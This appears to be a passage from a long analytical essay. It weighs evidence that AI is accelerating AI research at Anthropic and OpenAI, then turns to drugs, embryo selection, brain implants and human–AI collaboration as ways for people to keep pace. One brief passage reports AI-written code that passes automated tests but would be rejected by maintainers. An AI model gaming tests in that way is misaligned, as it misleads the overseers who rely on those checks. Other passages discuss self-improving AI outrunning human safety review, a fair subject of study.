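The fourfold figure is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if the gain were really fourfold, Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, meetings and thinking included. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that another staff survey had too few respondents and too coarse a question to reveal much about risk. Trials with software developers have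 also found that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

In a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without breaking it, which a fixed set of checks confirms. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

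Because the task stays the same, the test is good for comparing models with each other and with people. The number 52 means little by itself, since it depends on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic says not to read it as a speed-up of real training. The task also suits machines unusually well, because someone else has chosen the goal and the computer can check every attempt in moments. If this kind of work took up half of a project's time, making it 52 times faster would not quite double the project's overall speed.

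Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement, which is much harder to measure. It searched records of sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and found 129. It then showed Claude only the work up to each of those moments and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had proposed the better step. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

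Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had done badly, so this does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. At 127 other moments, when the researchers had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers choose well nine times in ten, Claude would have the better idea at about a quarter of all moments. Its suggestions would still be very useful if someone could tell when they were better.

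The judge could also be biased towards suggestions that sound like its own. It scores with hindsight, so almost any alternative to a choice that turned out badly may look wise. The second set of moments makes it unlikely that the judge favours Claude every time, but it can't rule out a bias that appears only when the human has made a mistake. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more trustworthy than either score because both models faced the same moments and the same judge, but it amounts to only about 17 moments.

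The essay also reports that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, has been doubling every four months instead of every seven. Its three examples don't show this acceleration, though three models are weak evidence of a trend. Claude Opus 3 could manage tasks of about 4 minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about 90 minutes a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that. That is four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second.

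### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, an outside organisation, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, a detailed summary by the AI news site Bot Mutiny (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not pay it.

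METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and clear answers. The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

| How METR estimated the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
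| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the last figure, which is the most awkward. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been faster than its scores suggested, which would make the later speed-up look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Only the first explanation would weaken METR's main finding. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

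A doubling of the pace doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that scores on the original index started rising 90% faster in April 2024, when AI systems could do far less research. That speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering. A new technique can therefore nearly double the pace without AI helping with the research.

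METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration, although it thinks factors other than AI probably mattered in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent a further speed-up.

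Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. This concern is reasonable, and arguably justified on safety grounds, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw all of it might not be convinced.

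Bot Mutiny mentions some other limits. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's tests, which makes further progress harder to see. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they describe the abilities most useful for AI research as getting harder to measure even as they improve.

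### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains, the July 2026 version of the policy sets two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
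2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Benzinga (2026), the company had become less confident of this judgement because its most concrete tests were reaching their limits. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic's central estimate in a private version of the report was just under two. Brinsa adds that the company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

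The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its threshold. By early November, Anthropic conceded in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks the company has crossed it.

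An estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and the baseline is disputable too. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace before AI helped was 20% above its average for the baseline period, 1.9 becomes about 1.6. But if coding agents were already speeding up research during 2025, METR's baseline is too high and the true ratio is larger. Still, the threshold is meant to give early warning, and its second condition requires only a plausible connection to AI. Waiting for certainty would make the warning much less useful, so Anthropic should act as though it has crossed the threshold.

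Cotra also argues that doubling overall progress requires a much bigger speed-up in researchers' work. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to contribute half of the progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms take thinking and experiments. If these matter equally and AI speeds up only the thinking, researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple the rate at which algorithms improve.

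To allow for uncertainty about the size of the overall speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, which means that researchers are working four to nine times as fast. She then raises her estimate of the researchers' speed-up to about ten times, because they have also been using up the easy discoveries faster. By that estimate, researchers at Anthropic do about ten days' work each day. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which she finds surprisingly close to her estimate.

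The match is less impressive than it looks because such reports are unreliable. The calculation is also very sensitive to its starting point. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4 instead of 2, algorithms would have to improve only 1.8 times as fast, and researchers work just over three times as fast.

Even a tenfold speed-up of researchers might not make the acceleration self-sustaining. If thinking counts for half of research effort, as Cotra assumes, ten times the thinking amounts to about three times the effort. Anthropic's models had gained 16 index units by Opus 4.8, so the increase in effort averages about 7% per unit, less than half of what Cunningham and colleagues' model requires for self-sustaining acceleration. Newer internal models have presumably gained more units, which would lower the average further, though the latest units could contribute more than the early ones. AI can therefore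 plausibly have doubled the pace of progress without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Cotra warns that superintelligence could be less than a year away if the acceleration compounds, but this part of the argument has the least evidence.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that the share of its research computing power used for "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months. Internal coding inference means running AI systems that write code for OpenAI's own staff.

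A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%, which would mean very different things. The figure also measures OpenAI's input to AI-assisted research, while METR's estimate for Anthropic measures the output.

Still, companies usually spend more on things they find useful, and Cunningham and colleagues show how outsiders could use this spending to estimate the strength of the feedback. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI systems as researchers reflects how much they contribute. Combined with a 2023 estimate of the value of better models relative to more copies, this method implies that the share would have to reach at least half of the research budget before the acceleration became self-sustaining. OpenAI has not published enough to show how far it is from that threshold,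 and the 2023 estimate may be badly out of date.

### The case for doubt

Many people who grant that AI helps with research still doubt it can do the difficult parts. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest goes very fast until those apples are gone, and then people have to climb for the rest. Cunningham and Shetty mention the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy among those who have noticed that AI agents mostly find the easy improvements.

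METR's assessment partly supports this view. It judged that, as of October 2026, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. In March, METR had found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard set of automated tests. A machine optimized to pass such tests can score very well and still produce work that people don't want.

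But on the most open-ended coding tasks, where even the engineer isn't sure what the answer should look like, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, again with Claude as the judge. In one such case, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, when people would normally have needed two or three days. Researchers at Anthropic also described "signs of life" to METR, hints that AI could soon make significant autonomous contributions to training.

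Anthropic's second answer is that AI research rarely depends on flashes of genius. Big ideas arrive years apart, and in between researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If this is right, AI could greatly speed up research without ever becoming good at choosing which problems to work on. This is a strong argument for partial acceleration but a weaker one for acceleration that continues indefinitely, since researchers may need a big idea when the small fixes stop working.

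The same framework covers David Thorstad's objections that hardware gains are slowing and research productivity is falling. The model already includes falling productivity, which *β* measures. Improvements from one chip to the next may be shrinking, but the world's total AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. That growth could stop if electricity or money ran out, or if the public would no longer tolerate it. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

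Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is harder to meet. There is now good evidence that progress has sped up at one company, some evidence that AI is the main cause, and hardly any public evidence that the speedup will continue without ever more people and computers. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence against a bottleneck, but METR had restricted access to Anthropic's systems, and some bottlenecks become obvious only when a company runs into them.

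AI companies may also exaggerate their progress to impress investors. That motive is a good reason to discount staff surveys and counts of code, but exaggeration doesn't fit well with what happened in August, when Anthropic's public report made the speed-up seem more modest than its private one did.

### Partial automation and the full loop

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI to AI research, AI improving AI without human help, or, as METR's July note points out, feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The claim that recursive self-improvement has begun could therefore be true, false or unproven, depending on the definition.

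Machines do most of the coding at Anthropic and a growing share of the experiments, but self-improvement in the full sense has not begun. People there still choose most of the research goals and decide which results to trust, and METR did not find that AI was improving itself without them.

Autonomy and acceleration need not occur together. Machines might take over all of AI research and then make slower and slower progress, as in the last row of the table of doublings. Progress might also speed up a great deal while people remained in charge of the research. METR criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking this second possibility when the company argued that its models posed little risk.

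The distinction matters for oversight because people can fall behind long before machines can improve without them. Suppose a thorough safety review of a new model takes three months. If the pace of development has doubled, developers make what used to be six months of progress before the review ends, even though people approved every step.

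## How far people can be enhanced

If machines are improving twice as fast as they were a couple of years ago, it matters how fast people can improve themselves. Drugs work within hours but do very little. Embryo selection might do somewhat more, but it would take about 25 years. Brain implants have transformed the lives of a few disabled people, but they haven't made anyone more intelligent.

### Drugs

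The usual "smart drugs" are modafinil, which doctors prescribe for narcolepsy, and the stimulants methylphenidate (Ritalin) and dextroamphetamine, which they prescribe for attention disorders. All three affect dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells and influences motivation. Nobody knows exactly how they would improve thinking.

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared modafinil, methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine with a placebo in healthy, rested adults. Modafinil improved test performance by 0.12 standard deviations and methylphenidate by 0.21, while dextroamphetamine had no effect. A standard deviation measures how much people differ and is 15 points on an IQ test, so these gains are comparable to two or three IQ points, although the studies didn't use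 IQ tests. With methylphenidate, a person who outscored 50% of the population would outscore about 58%.

Methylphenidate improved recall and sustained attention most, each by just over 0.4 standard deviations. Even these modest results may not carry over to ordinary use, because most of the studies tested people a couple of hours after a single dose, and when a study tried several doses, Roberts and colleagues used the results from the highest. They also cite an earlier review that found modafinil helped sleep-deprived people more than rested ones, and that these drugs may lead people to overrate their own performance.

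In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues tested the drugs on a task closer to difficult work. In the knapsack problem, a person chooses from items of different weights and values to find the most valuable set that a bag can hold. Taking the best-looking items first often fails, so searching systematically helps. Forty people aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions, at least a week apart. At each session they took a different drug or a placebo, without knowing which, and then worked through eight of these problems twice.

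People spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem on methylphenidate than on the placebo, and about 19 seconds longer on dextroamphetamine. They also moved more items in and out of the bag. But they were no more likely to find the best answer, the average value of their bags fell slightly, and each move added less value. Their first full bag was also closer to a random choice, which suggests that they were searching less systematically.

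In the trial, people who gained the most per move on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while the weaker performers rose above it. If that holds for other hard problems, the drugs are worst for the people one would want to enhance, such as the scientists who check AI systems. The trial can't establish this, because it tested only forty people on one kind of puzzle, but it is a good reason not to assume that someone who works harder on a drug is also thinking better.

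### Choosing embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation often have several embryos to choose from. A clinic can take a few cells from each, and a company can read the DNA and calculate a polygenic score. The score adds up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants that large studies have linked to test results or years of schooling. The parents pick the embryo with the highest score.

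The average gain over picking an embryo at random is

expected gain = *E*(*n*) × *σ* × *r*.

*E*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* embryos lies above the average one, in standard deviations, and is about 1.54 for ten embryos. *σ* is the spread of genetic potential among siblings. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) puts it at 7.5 IQ points. *r*, the accuracy of the score, is the correlation between predicted and actual genetic differences among siblings. With perfect prediction, selecting the best of ten embryos gives a gain of 1.54 × 7.5 × 1, or about 11.5 points, over the average embryo.

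| Embryos | Perfect accuracy | Accuracy of one-half | Accuracy of one-quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 4.7 |

Real genetic scores are far from perfect, and they predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers. Among strangers, a score for intelligence partly reflects upbringing, because educated parents tend to pass on their genes and also raise their children in homes with many books. Siblings grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction doesn't help in choosing between them.

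*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that the scores of the time would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. According to a *Guardian* investigation in October 2024, the American company Heliospect Genomics told prospective customers that choosing the best of ten embryos would add more than six points. An accuracy of one-half would add 5.8 points, so the company's claim implies an accuracy slightly above that, which is better treated as an optimistic figure for current scores than as an established one.

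A particular family also can't count on the average gain of 5.8 points, because siblings' IQs differ for many reasons that no score captures. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, the chosen child has roughly a one in three chance of scoring lower than a child from a randomly picked embryo would have.

Parents can already buy embryo screening that predicts intelligence. In June 2025 Nucleus Genomics began selling an embryo analysis that included IQ for $5,999, and by August *The Wall Street Journal* had reported prices of up to $50,000 for such services. Children chosen for their predicted intelligence are still too young to show whether the predictions were right, so nobody has measured the calculated gain.

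The gain from choosing among ten embryos is also tiny compared with what supporters of enhancement want. Their target of seven standard deviations is 105 IQ points above average, about 18 times that gain at an accuracy of one-half. To get close, scientists would have to repeat the selection many times in the laboratory, growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos and breeding from those. Shulman and Bostrom thought that five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might add up to 65 points, with perfect prediction. Scientists have bred mice from eggs grown out of stem cells, but as of 2025 no child had been born that way, and any such child would still need years to grow up.

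### Brain implants

Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses, which an electrode close to a cell can pick up. As Vance describes, to fit Neuralink's implant, a surgeon removes a small disc of skull and a robot sews threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The user then tries to move, or imagines moving, while a computer records the pulses. A program learns which pulse patterns go with which movements and can then turn new patterns into cursor movements. Speech implants work similarly. The user tries to say words, the program estimates the intended sounds, and a language model picks the most likely sentence.

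On 28 October 2026 Neuralink announced that a person with ALS, a disease that gradually destroys control of the muscles, had reached 75 words a minute in the first week of using its system. The system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words and an error rate of 5.8%. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) compares this with results from university laboratories. In 2023 a Stanford team reached 62 words a minute with 23.8% of words wrong, and a team at the University of California, San Francisco, reached 78 words a minute. Each of these results comes from a single patient.

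Neuralink's result is impressive but early and thinly documented. *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the trial is meant to include about six people. Its main measure is safety over 12 months, and speech is secondary. The company had not published a full paper or said what the patient was asked to say. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) reports that the speech trial already had a third participant in September, so the published figure may come from the participant who did best.

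The strongest evidence that a speech implant can work in everyday life comes from the University of California, Davis, because it covers long-term use at home and not just a fast first week. Casey Harrell, who has ALS, used an implant at home for 19 months and more than 3,800 hours, producing over 180,000 sentences. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his speech was 99% accurate. He could work full time without researchers on hand.

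Cursor control has improved too. Engineers measure it in bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. In 2017, three people in a Stanford trial reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second. By January 2026, Neuralink had 21 participants across its trials, and one of them had passed 10 bits per second within his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Neuralink says able-bodied people reach 8 to 10 with a mouse, but mouse scores depend on the test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, the mouse scored about 5 or 6 bits per second, and a wearable device that needs no surgery scored less than half a bit per second.

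In *Think Fast*, the rival company Paradromics reports over 200 bits a second for its implant, using a benchmark it designed itself. This figure measures how much information the device can carry, which may be more than a person has to send.

The hardware is still fragile. In Neuralink's second patient, 39% of the electrodes worked, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In the first patient, only 10 to 15% did. Synchron avoids open brain surgery by putting its device in a blood vessel. It saw no safety problems in six patients over a year, according to *21 People Have Brain Chips. Here's What Actually Happened to Them* (Blackwell, 2026), but such devices pick up far less brain activity than implants inside the brain. For those implants, Erler and Müller list bleeding, infection, scarring and brain damage among the risks.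 A paralysed person may reasonably accept those risks to speak again, but they are harder to justify for a healthy person who can already use a keyboard.

No implant has raised a healthy person's reasoning ability. The people in these trials had lost movement or speech, and the implants gave them a new way to act on what they were already thinking. The nearest thing to a counterexample is a 2018 experiment by Hampson and colleagues. It improved memory, not reasoning, by about a third in a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains.

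### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people don't think much faster than they can type or talk, contrary to what Musk's case for merging assumes. They estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second, while the senses take in about a billion.

A typist who produces 120 words a minute types two words, or about ten characters, a second. A reader could usually guess the next character in English text, so each one carries only about one bit of information on average. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. Slight differences in how hard the fingers hit the keys don't count, because they don't change the text.

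Zheng and Meister tested whether slow fingers are what holds people back, as Musk would say, by looking at activities in which people take in information without having to move much. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so it holds about 65 bits, and one record-holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion took in the order of a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits a second, and another memorised strings of ones and zeros at about 5. None of these rates is far above the typist's, which suggests that slow fingers are not the limit.

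By the same arithmetic, the Neuralink patient's 75 words a minute is about 6 bits a second, and a comfortable talking speed of 160 words a minute is about 13. A perfect speech implant would therefore roughly double the current result, but would be limited to the speed of ordinary conversation. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead of having surgery.

The figure of 10 bits a second is rough. The same survey gives 28 to 45 for reading, 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech in 17 languages. The speech figure is three times the survey's own figure for listening to English. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) used a different method and estimated the capacity of cognitive control, the brain's system for deciding what to attend to, at 3 or 4 bits a second. On any of these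 estimates, a human would be far slower than a machine that can take in millions of bits a second.

### Why a faster connection may not help

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) separates three things often lumped together as "bandwidth": how much brain activity an implant can record, how much of that a program can interpret, and how little of that the person means to say. While someone is choosing a word, several candidates may be active in the brain, along with words they have decided not to say. An implant that sent them all would be quicker than speech, but it wouldn't be expressing the person's thoughts. Someone still has to choose the words, and sending them faster doesn't speed up that choice.

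Jiang therefore expects large gains at first and much smaller ones later. An implant helps enormously if the connection from brain to hand is broken, and it may help a little if the connection is only slow. After that, the limit is how fast a person can decide what to do next. If a researcher spends a fifth of her day typing, an implant that made typing instantaneous would let her get through her work at most 25% faster.

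An implant also can't simply load a skill into the brain. A pianist's skill depends on her own hands, her hearing and years of correcting mistakes, so copying her brain activity into someone with different hands wouldn't produce another pianist. Brain stimulation might help people learn faster, but they would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could ever write plain facts into the brain.

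People also think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although examining them all at once would be a huge advantage. Nobody knows why the brain works this way. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

There are good objections to the estimate. Britton Sauerbrei, another neuroscientist, calls the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thinks that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics calculates that describing the positions of just 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions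 for each group, takes about 465 bits a second. The brain evidently handles far more than 10 bits a second when it keeps a body upright.

Angle is right about that, but it doesn't make the plan to keep up with AI workable. Reviewing code and other kinds of oversight require skills such as following an argument and noticing an error, which are on the slow side of the brain.

Angle's other point is that reading slow decisions may still take a fast device. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, although the plate itself is only a few characters long. This is a sound reason to build better implants, and Jiang agrees with it. It explains why companies want thousands of electrodes without showing that those electrodes would speed up anyone's thinking. (Angle also sells implants, so he has an obvious interest in the question.)

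The most important gap in Zheng and Meister's evidence is that all their measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside the brain that doesn't show up in behaviour. Jiang treats this as an open question that experiments will have to settle. Nobody has found such a stream so far, but if one exists, a good enough implant might be able to access it.

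The estimate also doesn't measure the quality of thought. A chess grandmaster and a beginner may choose moves at the same number of bits per second, but the grandmaster still wins. Enhancement could therefore help people think better without helping them think faster, and embryo selection aims to do this. Better judgement would be very valuable to anyone checking machines, but it wouldn't reduce the number of things they had to check.

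### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would avoid the speed limit, but engineers are very far from emulating a human. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

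Reproducing a mind would also take more than a map of its wiring. Scientists have had the wiring of a small worm with 302 neurons since 1986, and they still can't fully reproduce its behaviour in software. The map shows which cells connect, but it leaves out much of how strongly they affect each other and how the connections change with experience. Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the fly's wiring into a simple computer model that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding. The model is still much simpler than a copy of a particular fly, which would have to include whatever that fly had learned.

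Storage probably isn't the obstacle. Zheng and Meister calculate that recording the strength of every connection in a human brain would take about 50 terabytes, which would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. They argue that a person who learned at a champion's pace, day and night for a century, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. If so, most of the detail in the wiring may not matter to who somebody is. But nobody knows which details could safely be left out, so a careful engineer would have to scan nearly all of them.

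### Human generations and machine generations

Lo and Zhao put one cycle of AI training and deployment at three months to a year, so a human generation spans 25 to 120 cycles. If self-improvement shortened the cycle to a month, a generation would span at least 300 cycles.

Small gains compound over that many cycles. If each cycle made machines 5% better at some task, they would be about 3.4 times as good after 25 cycles and about 350 times as good after 120. Over the same period, parents who chose among ten embryos would have raised their child's expected IQ just once, by about six points.

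Implants improve faster than humans do over generations, but much more slowly than AI. The best speed for controlling a cursor with an implant rose from 3.7 bits a second in 2017 to about 10 in 2026, doubling roughly every six years. It now matches what a healthy person can do with a mouse. Trials can't be rushed much either. Neuralink's speech trial checks each patient's safety for 12 months, which is as long as one to four cycles of AI training. Such checks are worth keeping because a bad implant is much harder to replace than a bad program.

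Drugs are the only biological enhancement that can take effect quickly enough to match the pace of AI development, but their effects don't build up. Someone who takes methylphenidate every morning for ten years has no reason to expect a bigger boost at the end than at the start. The remaining option is to work closely with AI, which can enhance people more as quickly as the machines themselves improve.

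## Experiments on people who think and work with AI

Working closely with AI is the only form of enhancement that is already widespread. For example, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that about two-thirds of American doctors use language models. The effects of working with AI are also easy to test, because researchers can give AI to some people and withhold it from others. These experiments help researchers study whether a person still adds anything to a capable machine, and what happens to the person's own ability.

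### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly alone and 80% with AI, while the AI alone gets 90% right. Researchers call this augmentation, because the pair did better than the doctor alone. They would call it synergy only if the pair also beat the AI. The AI has enhanced the doctor, but it would diagnose her patients more accurately without her. Augmentation is good enough if the law requires a doctor, but otherwise a hospital that cares about accuracy and cost has a reason to keep her only if there is synergy.

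In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The results depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both of them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One study used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People were right about 81% of bird pictures on their own and 90% with the AI. They could spot fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than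 the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are bad at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule the machine. Someone who is right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question does barely better than chance, so she should nearly always have agreed with the AI. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep pace with machines, because as they improve, they outperform people at more tasks, as the AI did with the hotel reviews. Enhancement could put people ahead again at some of these tasks, as they were with the bird pictures, but only until the machines improved further.

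The type of task mattered too. Pairs did 0.27 worse than the better partner when people chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 better when they created something, such as text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could easily be chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work mixes parts that need ideas with routine parts that a machine can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each worked out the whole decision, and the person made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the job in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

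### Stronger models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images. AI agents found and read the 420 papers, and the researchers checked samples of the agents' work. The results were similar. Pairs did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better partner alone by 0.35. The 0.35 estimate is based on only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual ones. Pairs that divided the work did better than pairs that didn't, though other differences between the experiments might explain this.

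Part of the problem is how people and models converse. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Three language models given the same descriptions directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When participants talked to the models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. Participants without these models, who mostly used a search engine or their own knowledge, named a relevant condition more often.

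In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out necessary information. The models also made about two wrong suggestions for every right one, and people could barely tell them apart. The models in the trial, including GPT-4o, are now old, and a newer one might respond with better questions.

Doctors are better at using AI than the public, but they also leave much of its help unused. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnosis and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. GPT-4 helped more in a trial of 92 doctors described in another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. It raised scores for managing patients by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes per case.

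Wu and colleagues tested 101 American doctors on cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. With GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, the doctors wrote better treatment plans than with conventional resources, but they still scored below the leading models working alone. Doctors using the AI averaged fewer than two rounds of messages per case and often left out its good suggestions. Adding all its suggestions to their plans would have raised their scores above the AI's, so the doctors evidently knew useful things that the AI had missed. But this result was calculated rather than observed, and a hospital might get a similar benefit from a second AI. Wu and colleagues found that models from different companies caught some of each other's mistakes, provided a strong model did the final review.

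*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that chose between human and AI answers based on how confident each side said it was. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered the same questions, on subjects from science to detecting deception. The AI alone scored 68.9%, and the combination scored 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a program that always picked the better answer would have scored about 78%. This one missed nearly all of the possible gain because the AI's stated confidence was about the same whether it was right or wrong.

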